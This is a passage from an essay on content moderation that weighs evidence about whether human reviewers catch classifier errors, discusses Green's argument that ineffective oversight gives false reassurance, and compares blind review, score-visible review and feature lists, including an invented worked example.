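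There is less recent evidence on content moderators. Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Power Echoes*, asked 50 people to judge real disputes between customers and merchants from a Chinese review site. One group saw suggestions that they believed came from AI, but the researchers had prepared them from the judgements of real moderators. People without suggestions showed five biases in favour of the more powerful party. The suggestions reduced most of these biases but strengthened one and introduced another.

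The experiment shows that advice labelled as AI can change people's judgements, often for the better. Because the researchers made sure the advice was good, the experiment does not show whether people would have noticed bad advice, which is what matters to a user whose harmless post has a high classifier score.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green's larger concern is that ineffective oversight can do harm. A government worried about errors requires a person to approve an algorithm's decisions. The requirement reassures the public, so the government adopts an algorithm it might otherwise have rejected. If the person then fails to catch the errors, the algorithm does the same damage it would have done without oversight, and its owners can blame the person. When Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators.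 But the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, which the chief admitted was usually wrong.

Green therefore wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to obtain approval after a public review. A platform could gather such evidence by mixing posts with known correct labels into its reviewers' queues and attaching misleading scores to some of these posts. It could then publish how many of those scores the reviewers rejected.

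People do correct many of the mistakes algorithms make. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. YouTube's reviewers ordinarily clear millions of flagged videos each quarter, and Meta's reviewers granted 210 of 215 appeals over the Colombian cartoon. Green's pessimism about reviewers is less convincing for moderating posts than for predicting what someone will do, because a moderation mistake is often visible in the post itself, whereas a judge cannot see whether a defendant will commit another crime.

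But the cartoon case also supports Green's point about false reassurance, because the many successful appeals did not remove the image from the matching bank.

Another answer is that fallible reviewers may still be better than none. Green does not propose letting algorithms run unsupervised, and accepts that some algorithms should not be used at all. A court can realistically decide not to use a risk score, but it is much harder for a platform to do without classifiers when it receives more posts than people could ever read. The practical question for platforms is therefore how to make review work better.

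### Hiding the machine's verdict

In blind review, the reviewer judges a post without seeing the classifier's score or anyone else's decision. In the closest direct evidence from moderation, Rottier and colleagues found that police specialists agreed much less when they could not see earlier votes. Those votes came from people rather than software, and higher agreement does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, but the result suggests that a second reviewer adds less than expected if they can see the first decision. Assigning an appeal to a new reviewer therefore helps more if that reviewer also judges it blind.

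Blind review often deprives reviewers of useful information by hiding the classifier's score. In an invented example, reviewers hear appeals over 1,000 removals, 900 of which were correct.

| | Blind review | Score visible |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts restored | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Rule-breaking posts restored by mistake | 90 of 900 | 36 of 900 |
| Total mistakes | 110 | 86 |

Showing reviewers the score reduces the total number of mistakes, but it leaves 50 harmless posts removed instead of 20. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would show the score, even though users whose posts were wrongly removed would have a better chance of getting them back without it.

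As a compromise, the reviewer can decide first and see the score afterwards. Green cites evidence that asking for a preliminary decision can improve how people use an algorithm's advice. In the example, blind reviewers would disagree with the classifier about 170 posts, and a second person could examine only those. The 20 harmless posts that the first reviewer failed to recognise would stay down.

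Platforms could also show reviewers the features the software detected without showing its conclusion. *ComplLLM* (2026) compares these approaches in an experiment on judging toxic conversations. Participants decide either without help, with a list of features such as explicit insults, or with only the AI's label of "toxic" or "not toxic". A list of features can direct reviewers to something they might have missed while leaving the judgement to them. It can also distract them from anything the software did not detect, such as the Portuguese words on the breast cancer post.

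Even with the score hidden, a review is not fully blind if software flagged everything in the queue. Reviewers will learn that most items break a rule and may start to assume it. Adding ordinary posts to the queue would weaken that assumption, though it would create some extra work. Ordinary posts would not have helped the Google reviewer who confirmed the flag on a father's medical photographs, because the reviewer did not know why the father had taken them. Reviewers need to see the user's explanation even when they should not see the score.

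### Results at the scale of a large platform

Deference probably occurs on large platforms too, since researchers have found it among police officers and other professionals, and paid moderators have less time per decision than most of them. The effect of a longer form on who appeals should also carry over, but not AppealMod's exact figures. People banned from r/pics can still look at its pictures, but people banned from a Facebook group can't see it at all, so Atreja and colleagues expect more of them to complete a form, which would save moderators less work. Company reviewers are also supposed to apply a written policy, so they have less freedom than volunteers to pardon someone who apologises.

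Direct conversation is the hardest feature to reproduce. Reddit moderators permanently banned more than 4.9 million users from subreddits in 2021, and Atreja and colleagues calculate that a 5% appeal rate would produce roughly 250,000 appeals. In their experiment, an appeal that moderators answered typically involved five messages.

The number of reviewers a platform needs also varies greatly by language. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated a system in which AI selects tweets for people to review. About 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent most engagement with hateful tweets in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a comparable result, because it had more tweets and the detection software performed worse. In every language, removing everything the AI flagged would either delete a lot of harmless content or miss much of the hate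 speech. A platform with too few Arabic reviewers may be tempted to let them rely on the classifier's score, even though the score is less reliable in Arabic.
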